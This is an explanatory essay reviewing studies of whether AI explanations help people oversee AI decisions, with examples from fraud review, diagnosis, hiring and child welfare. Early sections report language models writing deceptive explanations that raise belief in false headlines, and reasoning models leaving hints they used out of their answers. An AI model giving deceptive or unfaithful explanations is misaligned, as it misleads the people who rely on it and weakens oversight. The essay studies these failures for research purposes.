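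A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, this is good evidence that the explanations made the wrong verdicts more persuasive.

The title's claim that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones is weaker, because Danry and colleagues measured persuasion by how far people moved their ratings. People who already lean towards the truth have less room to move when an honest explanation agrees with them.

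In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), some explanations gave false facts, which people could recognise only with outside knowledge. Others were logically invalid, so the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. One, for example, supported a headline about a television network's plans to expand by stating that the network had hired a politician's former campaign manager. Readers can see that gap without checking any facts. Invalid explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines. One sentence in the preprint gives this result backwards, but the published abstract confirms that people found invalid explanations less credible.

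The researchers' answer key for the trivia looks unreliable. One of their examples marks the claim that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, even though flight recorders are bright orange. This doesn't affect the main results, but it shows why researchers should check planted errors against a reliable source.

### When the text reads well but isn't what happened

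Researchers have also planted errors in written reasoning to compare ways of presenting it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people checked solutions to school maths problems. In all these experiments, a careful reader with enough knowledge could in principle find the flaw.

An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that unfaithful reasoning can present a valid path to the solution and still omit factors that affected the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models mentioned a hint they had received in about 87.5% of the texts they wrote before answering but in only about 28.6% of their answers, so someone who read only an answer would usually not have known about the hint.

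People often assume that explanations are faithful. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them took at least some of its explanations as fairly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers.

Readers can't detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it more carefully. Suppose one model diagnoses pneumonia from the lung and another from the hospital tag, and both write, "The lower left lung is cloudy, which suggests pneumonia." Even an excellent radiologist can't tell from this text which model used the lung. The radiologist can confirm that the lung is cloudy, but not that the model based its diagnosis on the cloudiness.

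### Which steps mattered to the model?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. The study used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 simple maths problems that both models had solved correctly.

To find out whether an earlier sentence *s<sub>c</sub>* influenced a later sentence *s<sub>t</sub>*, the researchers deleted *s<sub>c</sub>*, kept everything else before *s<sub>t</sub>*, and had the model write the next sentence again. They counted *s<sub>c</sub>* as an influence if

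*M*(*q*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) ≉ *M*(*q*, the same sentences without *s<sub>c</sub>*)

where *M* is the next sentence that the model writes, *q* is the problem, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. They turned off the randomness in the model's writing, so only the deletion could cause a change.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Of the four sentences offered as options, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began the next one with "So first, maybe I should find". A natural guess would have been an earlier sentence that gave the distance.

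Eighty people each answered 50 such questions, choosing one of four earlier sentences. They also saw how the later sentence would change. They got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. People did much better on questions about DeepSeek-R1 (37.8% right) than on those about Qwen-3 (20.9%).

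This is good evidence that people can't easily work out what led a model to write a particular sentence. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a bad reason for the final answer, because deleting a sentence like "let me break this down" may change what the model writes next without changing its solution. The deletion test can also miss information that the model used but could get elsewhere. The problem stated that each sprint was 60 metres, so the model could still find the distance after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Someone who chose that sentence may have correctly identified the information the model needed. A test closer to oversight would use steps whose removal changes the final answer.

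### What participants need to see

Participants need evidence of how the model behaves when its input changes to judge whether an explanation is faithful. In the pneumonia example, a researcher could show them the same X-ray with the hospital tag removed. If the diagnosis changes, the tag influenced it, and an explanation that mentions only the lung left out something important. The researcher should also test removing an irrelevant mark of the same size, since some models might change their diagnosis after any edit.

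An experiment could use several models that rely on the lung and several that rely on the tag, all of which produce the same diagnoses and written explanations for the original X-rays. One randomly chosen group of participants would see only these diagnoses and explanations. Another would also see the ones for the edited X-rays. Both groups would judge whether each explanation gives the real basis for the diagnosis.

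The group that sees only the originals is the control and should be unable to tell the models apart. If the other group does better, participants can use evidence from edited cases to detect unfaithful explanations. This result would not show that they could choose useful edits themselves. To test that, the researcher would have to let participants decide what to change without telling them about the tag.

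## What an explanation could add, and what the statistics can bear

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can work out how much an explanation could improve decisions by comparing the best scores a person could get with and without it. If the two scores are close, even perfect participants would gain very little, and a small experiment would probably miss the gain.

### The most there is to find

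Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people working alone do worse. Someone who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones should accept them all and score 80.

Now suppose each answer comes with a heat map, and odd-looking heat maps flag 10 of the AI's 20 errors but also 5 of its right answers. People working alone get 70% of these 15 flagged cases right.

| | Cases | AI right | Best choice | Expected right decisions |
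|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 5 (33%) | Own judgement (70%) | 10.5 |
| Not flagged | 85 | 75 (88%) | Follow the AI | 75 |

The best possible score is 85.5, so the heat maps can add at most 5.5 points for someone who already uses the AI as well as possible without them. A study could find a larger gain if its participants scored below 80 without the heat maps, perhaps because they rejected too many of the AI's correct answers. But telling those participants how accurate the AI is might have raised their scores as much.

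### Two ways to fall short

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare real participants with an ideal user who knows how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case. The ideal user picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The researchers then split a participant's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R<sub>m</sub>*) / (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

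discrimination loss = (*R<sub>m</sub>* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

*R* is the ideal user's score, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better. *B* is the participant's score. *R<sub>m</sub>* is the best score available to someone who sides with the AI as often as the participant does.

In the heat-map example, *R* is 85.5 and *R*<sub>0</sub> is 80. Suppose one participant uses their own judgement in only five cases, all of them flagged. Each adds 0.37 expected correct decisions (70% minus 33%), for a score of 81.8. No other choice of five cases would give a higher expected score, so this participant's whole shortfall from *R* is reliance loss.

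A second participant uses their own judgement in 15 cases, which is the ideal number, but only 5 of them are flagged. If this person is also right 70% of the time on the other 10, they score 80.0. They rely on the AI exactly the right amount and still lose the entire benefit, all of it through discrimination loss. (For simplicity, this counts every case. Guo and colleagues measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree.)

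The distinction affects the remedy. The first participant might need to be told that their own judgement is better on flagged cases, while the second needs an explanation that makes the AI's errors easier to recognise.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

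In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user gained almost nothing from their answers, so no explanation could have produced a team that clearly beat the AI.

These benchmarks are estimates. If every review in a dataset is different, a naive calculation assumes the ideal user knows the right answer to each one, which produces a perfect score. Researchers can avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the ideal user's rule on held-out cases. Guo and colleagues used the naive calculation for their main results, then checked that their conclusions held with grouped cases.

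### A means to an end

Guo and colleagues prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that most explanations add nothing for an ideal user who can already extract all the information in a case. Software computes a typical heat map from the case and the AI's output, so the heat map can't contain any information about the right answer that isn't already in them. In the example above, a perfect reader of X-rays wouldn't need the flags.

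Such explanations can therefore help only because people miss some of the information in a case. Guo and colleagues recommend checking two things before an experiment. The first is how much an ideal user gains from knowing the details of each case rather than only the overall odds. If the gain is small, the task is a poor test of any explanation. The second is how much information the case details add to people's unaided decisions. If people already use nearly all the information, an explanation can add little.

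The second check helps explain why explanations barely changed accuracy in another task from Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The changes ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues calculated that most of the explanations offered almost no information beyond people's own decisions. A pilot without explanations could have revealed this.

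For the hotel reviews, heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points over the AI's answer alone (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13). But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights can't show which reviews the AI got wrong. They probably helped by making people follow an AI that was much more accurate than they were, so most of the 10-point gain may not have come from what the real heat maps showed.

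### Is the ideal user a fair yardstick?

The calculation depends on a score, and people may care about things the score leaves out. Readers raised this objection to *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post in which Jessica Hullman, one of the paper's authors, described the approach. One reader pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a black box, however accurate it is. An explanation could persuade the radiologist to use the AI, but an experiment that gives everyone the AI can't measure that effect.

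Another reader imagined an AI that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her decision would score worse on regret, though she may have good reasons for it. Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases where researchers have chosen the wrong score, but said that much of the field has no clear goal even where one is easy to choose.

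The usual definition of overreliance also includes cases where the person made the best available choice. In an earlier post, Hullman described someone who accepts an AI's answer because it is more likely to be right than their own. If the answer turns out to be wrong, most researchers would call this overreliance. In the heat-map example, even the ideal user follows the 10 unflagged errors, so overreliance can't fall below 50% without lowering the score. It would be unfair to blame the person for this, but a hospital deciding whether human oversight is enough still needs to know that half the errors would get through.

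### Information only the human has

Supervisors often know something the AI doesn't, as when a doctor has spoken to the patient. The ideal user's score is too low if it leaves this knowledge out. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether an ideal user who sees the AI's inputs does better when also given people's unaided decisions. If so, people are using information that the AI lacks, and the benchmark should include their decisions.

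In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens to such information when people read an AI's reasoning. In a preregistered experiment, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of "personality fit", which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

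Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, one saw a brief version, and one saw an extensive version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra rating | Accuracy gain with extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
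| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning stuck more closely to the AI even when they knew it was missing the most important fact. They also gained 2 to 3 points less from having that fact. "Crowds out" is a strong phrase, since they kept more than four fifths of the gain. Part of the difference may come from the first phase, where Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy. If the group that saw reasoning started higher, it could gain less without ending up lower. Comparing the groups' accuracy in the second phase would show more directly whether reasoning did harm.

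Still, an experiment that gives the participant and the AI the same information can't detect this kind of harm. Researchers who study oversight should include cases where the participant has a relevant fact that the AI lacks.

### How many people?

The power of a study is its chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two proportions, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is about

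*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. In the heat-map example, the proportions are 0.80 and 0.855:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.124) / 0.055² ≈ 740

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more careful or more trusting than others. If each person judges *m* cases and answers from the same person correlate at ρ, the researcher has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 cases each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 2,140 judgements per group, or 107 people.

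Giving each person more cases helps surprisingly little. With 100 cases each, the study would still need about 80 people per group.

The estimate of 107 is optimistic because it assumes that participants use the heat maps perfectly. If they get half the possible benefit, an increase from 80% to 82.75%, the study needs about 455 people per group.

### Cases are a sample too

A researcher who shows the same 20 X-rays to 10,000 people will learn very precisely how an explanation affects decisions about those 20 X-rays, but a hospital wants to know how explanations will affect decisions about the X-rays it will see next year.

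Suppose the effect of an explanation varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 cases, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points, and a margin of error of about 7 points. That margin is larger than the entire 5.5-point benefit, and recruiting more people can't reduce it. Using 200 cases would reduce it to about 2 points.

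The remedy is to give participants different cases from a large pool and to analyse the results with a statistical model that lets the explanation's effect vary across both people and cases. This is especially important for cases where the AI is wrong, since a study with 20 cases may contain only four errors.

### Comparing the two effects

Many researchers test an explanation's effects on right and wrong outputs separately and compare the *p*-values, which can be badly misleading.

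Suppose each group has 100 people, who each see 16 right outputs and 4 wrong ones. The explanation raises the share of right outputs they follow from 70% to 75%, and the share of wrong ones from 60% to 65%. With the same correlation of 0.1, the first increase is significant (*p* = 0.045) and the second isn't (*p* = 0.20). Both increases are five percentage points, and the second has a higher *p*-value mainly because there were fewer wrong outputs. A researcher who looked only at significance might wrongly report that explanations increase appropriate reliance without increasing overreliance.

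An interaction test avoids this by estimating the difference between the two effects, which here is zero. It usually needs a much larger sample than testing either effect alone. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 15 diagnoses each. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right (73% of the time) and lowered it when the AI was wrong. An interaction test can show whether a difference like this is larger than chance would produce.

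### Many outcomes and changing stories

An explanation study can measure many outcomes, including accuracy, agreement, overreliance, switching, confidence and trust. If an explanation does nothing and a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant. Researchers usually address this by choosing one primary outcome and applying a stricter threshold to the rest. In preregistration, they publish that choice before collecting data, along with the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the planned analysis. A preregistered study can still have a bad design, but readers can check whether the researchers changed their plan after seeing the results.

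*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed considerably between versions, which shows how fragile such results can be. In the study, groups of 20 people solved abstract visual puzzles with an AI that was right on six out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who read explanations by a language model found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option.

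The first version, "The Persuasion Paradox" (April 2026), reported that these error-recovery rates differed significantly (*p* < .001). The test statistic was the same as the one for overall accuracy and had five degrees of freedom, which means six groups, although only four groups had seen the AI's answers and could recover from its errors. The August revision, which has a new title, reports a new test of the four groups, with *p* = .055.

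That doesn't show that the rates are equal. Each group made only 80 judgements about wrong answers, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of more than about 20 points. A bigger problem is that the two groups saw answers from different AI models, on puzzles the researchers had selected separately for each group. Each group's recovery rate comes from only four AI errors, and the explanation group's four may have been harder to notice.

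The "paradox" came mainly from a smaller experiment, in which 27 people solved puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last stage, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The revised paper still includes this result, but everyone saw an explanation at the last stage, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle again.

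Cohen and colleagues found that people answered LSAT questions much more accurately with a language model's explanations (72.5%) than with only the AI's answer (48.5%). With explanations, people followed the AI more often when it was right and recovered more often when it was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%). However, even the revised paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery in this experiment, so the recovery result needs checking.

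The accuracy result also needs repeating with more people. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 559 people solved ten LSAT-style problems. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning did about as well as people who saw only its answer. The two studies used different explanations, which could be part of the reason their results differ.

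### What the pooled results say

Meta-analyses reduce the problem of small samples by combining many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

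People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. For identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and people with AI 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and people with AI 69%.

Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to these results. But this comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it is much less informative than randomly giving explanations to some people and not others. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that some studies used 500 distinct images and others as few as 15, and that their model didn't account for the resulting uncertainty.

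Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, addressed the question more directly by comparing people who got an AI's output and an explanation with people who got only the output. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

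An update in October 2026 seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (*p* = .002).

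This is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The comparison is with people who had no AI, so the gain may only reflect a greater willingness to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the analysis as exploratory and didn't correct for testing many such factors. Smaller experiments reported larger improvements over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

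These averages don't rule out that explanations help under particular conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In studies that gave explanations and told participants whether their decisions had been right, people working with AI tended to do better than either people alone or AI alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigns both explanations and feedback, then measures how well people judge new cases after the feedback stops.

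## Studies with professionals and systems in use

Most experiments on AI explanations give lay people an unfamiliar task. Professionals doing their own work know what a normal case looks like, and they often have records to check or a colleague to ask. They might get more out of an explanation than lay people do, or they might need it less.

### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Researchers at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud-detection software, have worked on three studies of explanations with professional fraud analysts. The first two involved a system in which a model scores every order at an online retailer for risk. It approves about 82% of orders, rejects about 3%, and leaves the uncertain ones to analysts.

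In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed uncertain orders in three stages. They first saw only the order's details, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most. Three popular feature attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

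The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57–60% with the score and an explanation. They seemed to do best without any AI. Explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using orders they hadn't seen. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, and analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague. In two new control arms, analysts saw fake explanations that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

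The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

lost revenue = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate orders) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

An approved fraud costs three times the order's value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. Blocking a legitimate customer costs less, because the customer may pay another way. A legitimate order counts four times because the customer will probably come back. The researchers estimated these weights from data and conversations with the analysts.

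The second column of figures below shows how accurate the analysts would have been if only 15% of the orders had been fraudulent, calculated from their error rates in the first experiment.

| What analysts saw | First experiment: accuracy at 50% fraud | Same error rates at 15% fraud | Second experiment: accuracy | Second experiment: lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 77% | 76.6% | 9.5% |
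| Details and score | 51.0% | 72% | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Score and random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, explanations did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue compared with the score alone, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. Explanations slowed the analysts down, from an average of 51 seconds per order to between 58 and 67.

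Accuracy was a poor guide to the retailer's interests. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy but also the highest losses. An analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm, but would have lost about 13% of revenue (assuming fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value).

The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27–36% with a real explanation. They rated the fake explanations much lower, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong, but their decisions hardly changed.

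### Why the two experiments disagree

The earlier study did not find a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that it found a significant gain from explanations. Neither experiment, then, showed a clear benefit from explanations. The score itself lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by nearly 6 in the second.

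The fraud rate accounts for some of this. At 15% fraud, the error rates from the first experiment would have made analysts with explanations slightly more accurate than analysts with the details alone, so the finding that analysts did best without AI depended on an artificial mix of orders. But analysts with the score alone would still have been the least accurate, so the analysts must also have behaved differently in the second experiment. Seeing so much fraud in the first experiment may have unsettled them, or they may have got used to the system by the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's impossible to say which mattered.

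Both experiments also introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, so their effects can't be separated from the effect of practice. The second study could have missed real harm from the explanations, because each arm contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% with a real explanation, but that sample is too small to tell a drop of this size from chance.

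### Do automatic scores predict human benefit?

Studies with analysts are expensive, so developers often use automatic quality scores to compare explanation methods. In April 2026, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues) tested whether those scores predict how people respond. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value, the game theory concept behind SHAP.

A Shapley value comes from revealing a case's features to the model one at a time, in every possible order:

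φ<sub>*i*</sub> = average over all orders of [ *v*(features before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(features before *i*) ]

Here *v* is the model's expected output given only the listed features. Suppose the expected fraud risk is 10% given no features, 30% given only the delivery country, 20% given only the price, and 60% given both. The country adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The price's Shapley value is 20, and the two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%.

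The eight versions differ in how they represent a feature missing from the model's input. One replaces it with zero, for example, and another with values drawn from other cases. The choice can change which features an explanation lists first.

Thirty-seven people, including professional analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, some without an explanation. No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the best-performing version, the data are compatible with anything from a 19% fall to a 74% rise in the odds of a correct decision. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50%, while others barely affected confidence.

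Across all the versions, none of the standard automatic scores was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence. One score measures how few features an explanation concentrates on, and another measures how quickly the model becomes certain as the most important features are restored. A version called "filtered conditional" scored best on both, but participants were more likely than average to call it confusing.

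This is a good reason not to use such scores as evidence that people will understand an explanation. It is less informative about oversight, because the analysis tested whether the scores predicted clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Raising confidence without improving decisions is not a worthwhile goal for an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this combination a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. To show that automation bias had occurred, they would have to report whether people followed wrong scores more often when they had an explanation.

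### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases without AI established a baseline. For the cases with AI, 226 clinicians saw predictions with heat maps and 231 saw predictions alone.

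Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Clinicians followed these predictions even though the heat maps showed the bias. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with the baseline, and the heat maps did not prevent this drop. Predictions from a sound model, shown with heat maps, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

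The 4.4 points shouldn't count as a success for heat maps, because they include the effect of the prediction itself. The failure with the biased model is more informative, since the trial had a large control arm without heat maps and the fault caused real clinical errors. But the clinicians were diagnosing patients, not inspecting the model, and each saw only a handful of its predictions. Someone who reviewed a hundred heat maps from the same model might well have noticed the pattern.

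### An AI that gets steadily worse

A system that has worked well for months can also break. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). In their trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the third 10 and none of the last 10.

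Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last three blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, which didn't help. In the last block this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable.

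Participants did better than these answers suggest. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means they rejected 58% of the wrong advice. Many of them must have overruled the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was broken. Hospitals need staff to report malfunctions as well as reject wrong outputs, because rejecting one output doesn't protect later patients.

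The figure of 18 is hard to interpret without a group whose AI stayed at 90%. Some people would probably report a decline in a stable system if a researcher asked whether it had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell, although those answers didn't get worse. The researchers add that confidence fell faster than trust, but they didn't test the difference. They rely on the drop in confidence becoming significant one block earlier. Confidence and trust after the advice both ended about 0.4 points lower on the five-point scales.

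The trial randomised when people saw the advice but gave nobody an explanation of it, so it can't show whether explanations would have revealed the malfunction. The sequence was also extreme, since few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, researchers deliberately gave physicians extremely unsafe advice, partly because borderline treatment decisions have no agreed right answer. Less extreme errors might be harder to notice, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on how often physicians would follow dangerous advice.

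### Screening early-stage innovations

Some professional decisions have no clear right answer, even at the extremes. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. It had received far more ideas for improving access to health care than it could fund, so screeners had to decide which deserved a closer look. The experiment used 48 submissions and 228 screeners, 72 of them experts.

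OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with written reasons. Screeners followed the AI's subjective objections 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, but reasons made no difference for factual objections. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

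A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but that the AI's written reasons increased compliance without improving decision quality. It also warns that these reasons may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

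The consultancy Okoone describes a 2026 version that used four experts' judgements as the answer key. In that version, written reasons reduced "productive overrides", where a person rejects a wrong recommendation. Screeners who saw reasons more often accepted the AI's recommendation to drop an idea that the experts would have kept.

The overall agreement rate would not have shown this, because screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% when they hadn't seen its recommendation.

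In the 2025 version, both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners, but Okoone writes that adding reasons removed the improvement. The safer conclusion, which both accounts support, is that adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve decisions. Decisions were judged by how close they came to the experts' view, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected ideas would have worked.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

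A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced errors that nobody could ethically have planted into a system that helps to decide whether a child is in danger.

Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from official records. Some of the database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some families got the wrong score, though most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

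Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The outcomes mostly supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The highest-risk cases carried a label that made investigation the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that shouldn't have had it.

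De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff often overrode the tool when it was wrong. Staff clearly weren't following it blindly, but the same figures could come from people who never suspected an error. Suppose a caller's story and the family's records lead a worker to estimate a risk score of 18, while the screen shows 12. The worker averages the two and gets 15. For another family, the worker's estimate and the screen are both 12. The first family is more likely to get an investigation, even though the worker only gave some weight to each source and never suspected that the tool was wrong.

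This matters a great deal for finding faults in the system, as the heart-sound trial showed, but it may not matter much for oversight of individual cases, since the child gets the investigation either way.

### What observation can establish, and what it can't

The child-welfare study shows how trained people responded to a fault that nobody had warned them about, on real cases and over many months. A laboratory experiment can't reproduce that because participants know that someone is watching and that no child will come to harm, and they may expect a trick.

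The study can't show what the same workers would have done with the correct scores. The closest comparison is between families who should all have been labeled highest risk but whose displayed scores differed. Staff investigated these families at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the fault had affected families at random, this comparison would be nearly as good as an experiment. But it affected families with particular kinds of records, which staff could look up themselves.

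The study also cannot show why the staff did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the staff's access to the original records and their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. Both explanations are plausible, and both set the staff apart from the participants in the heart-sound trial, who had little information besides the recording. A hotline worker hired after the tool was introduced would lack that earlier experience and might do worse.

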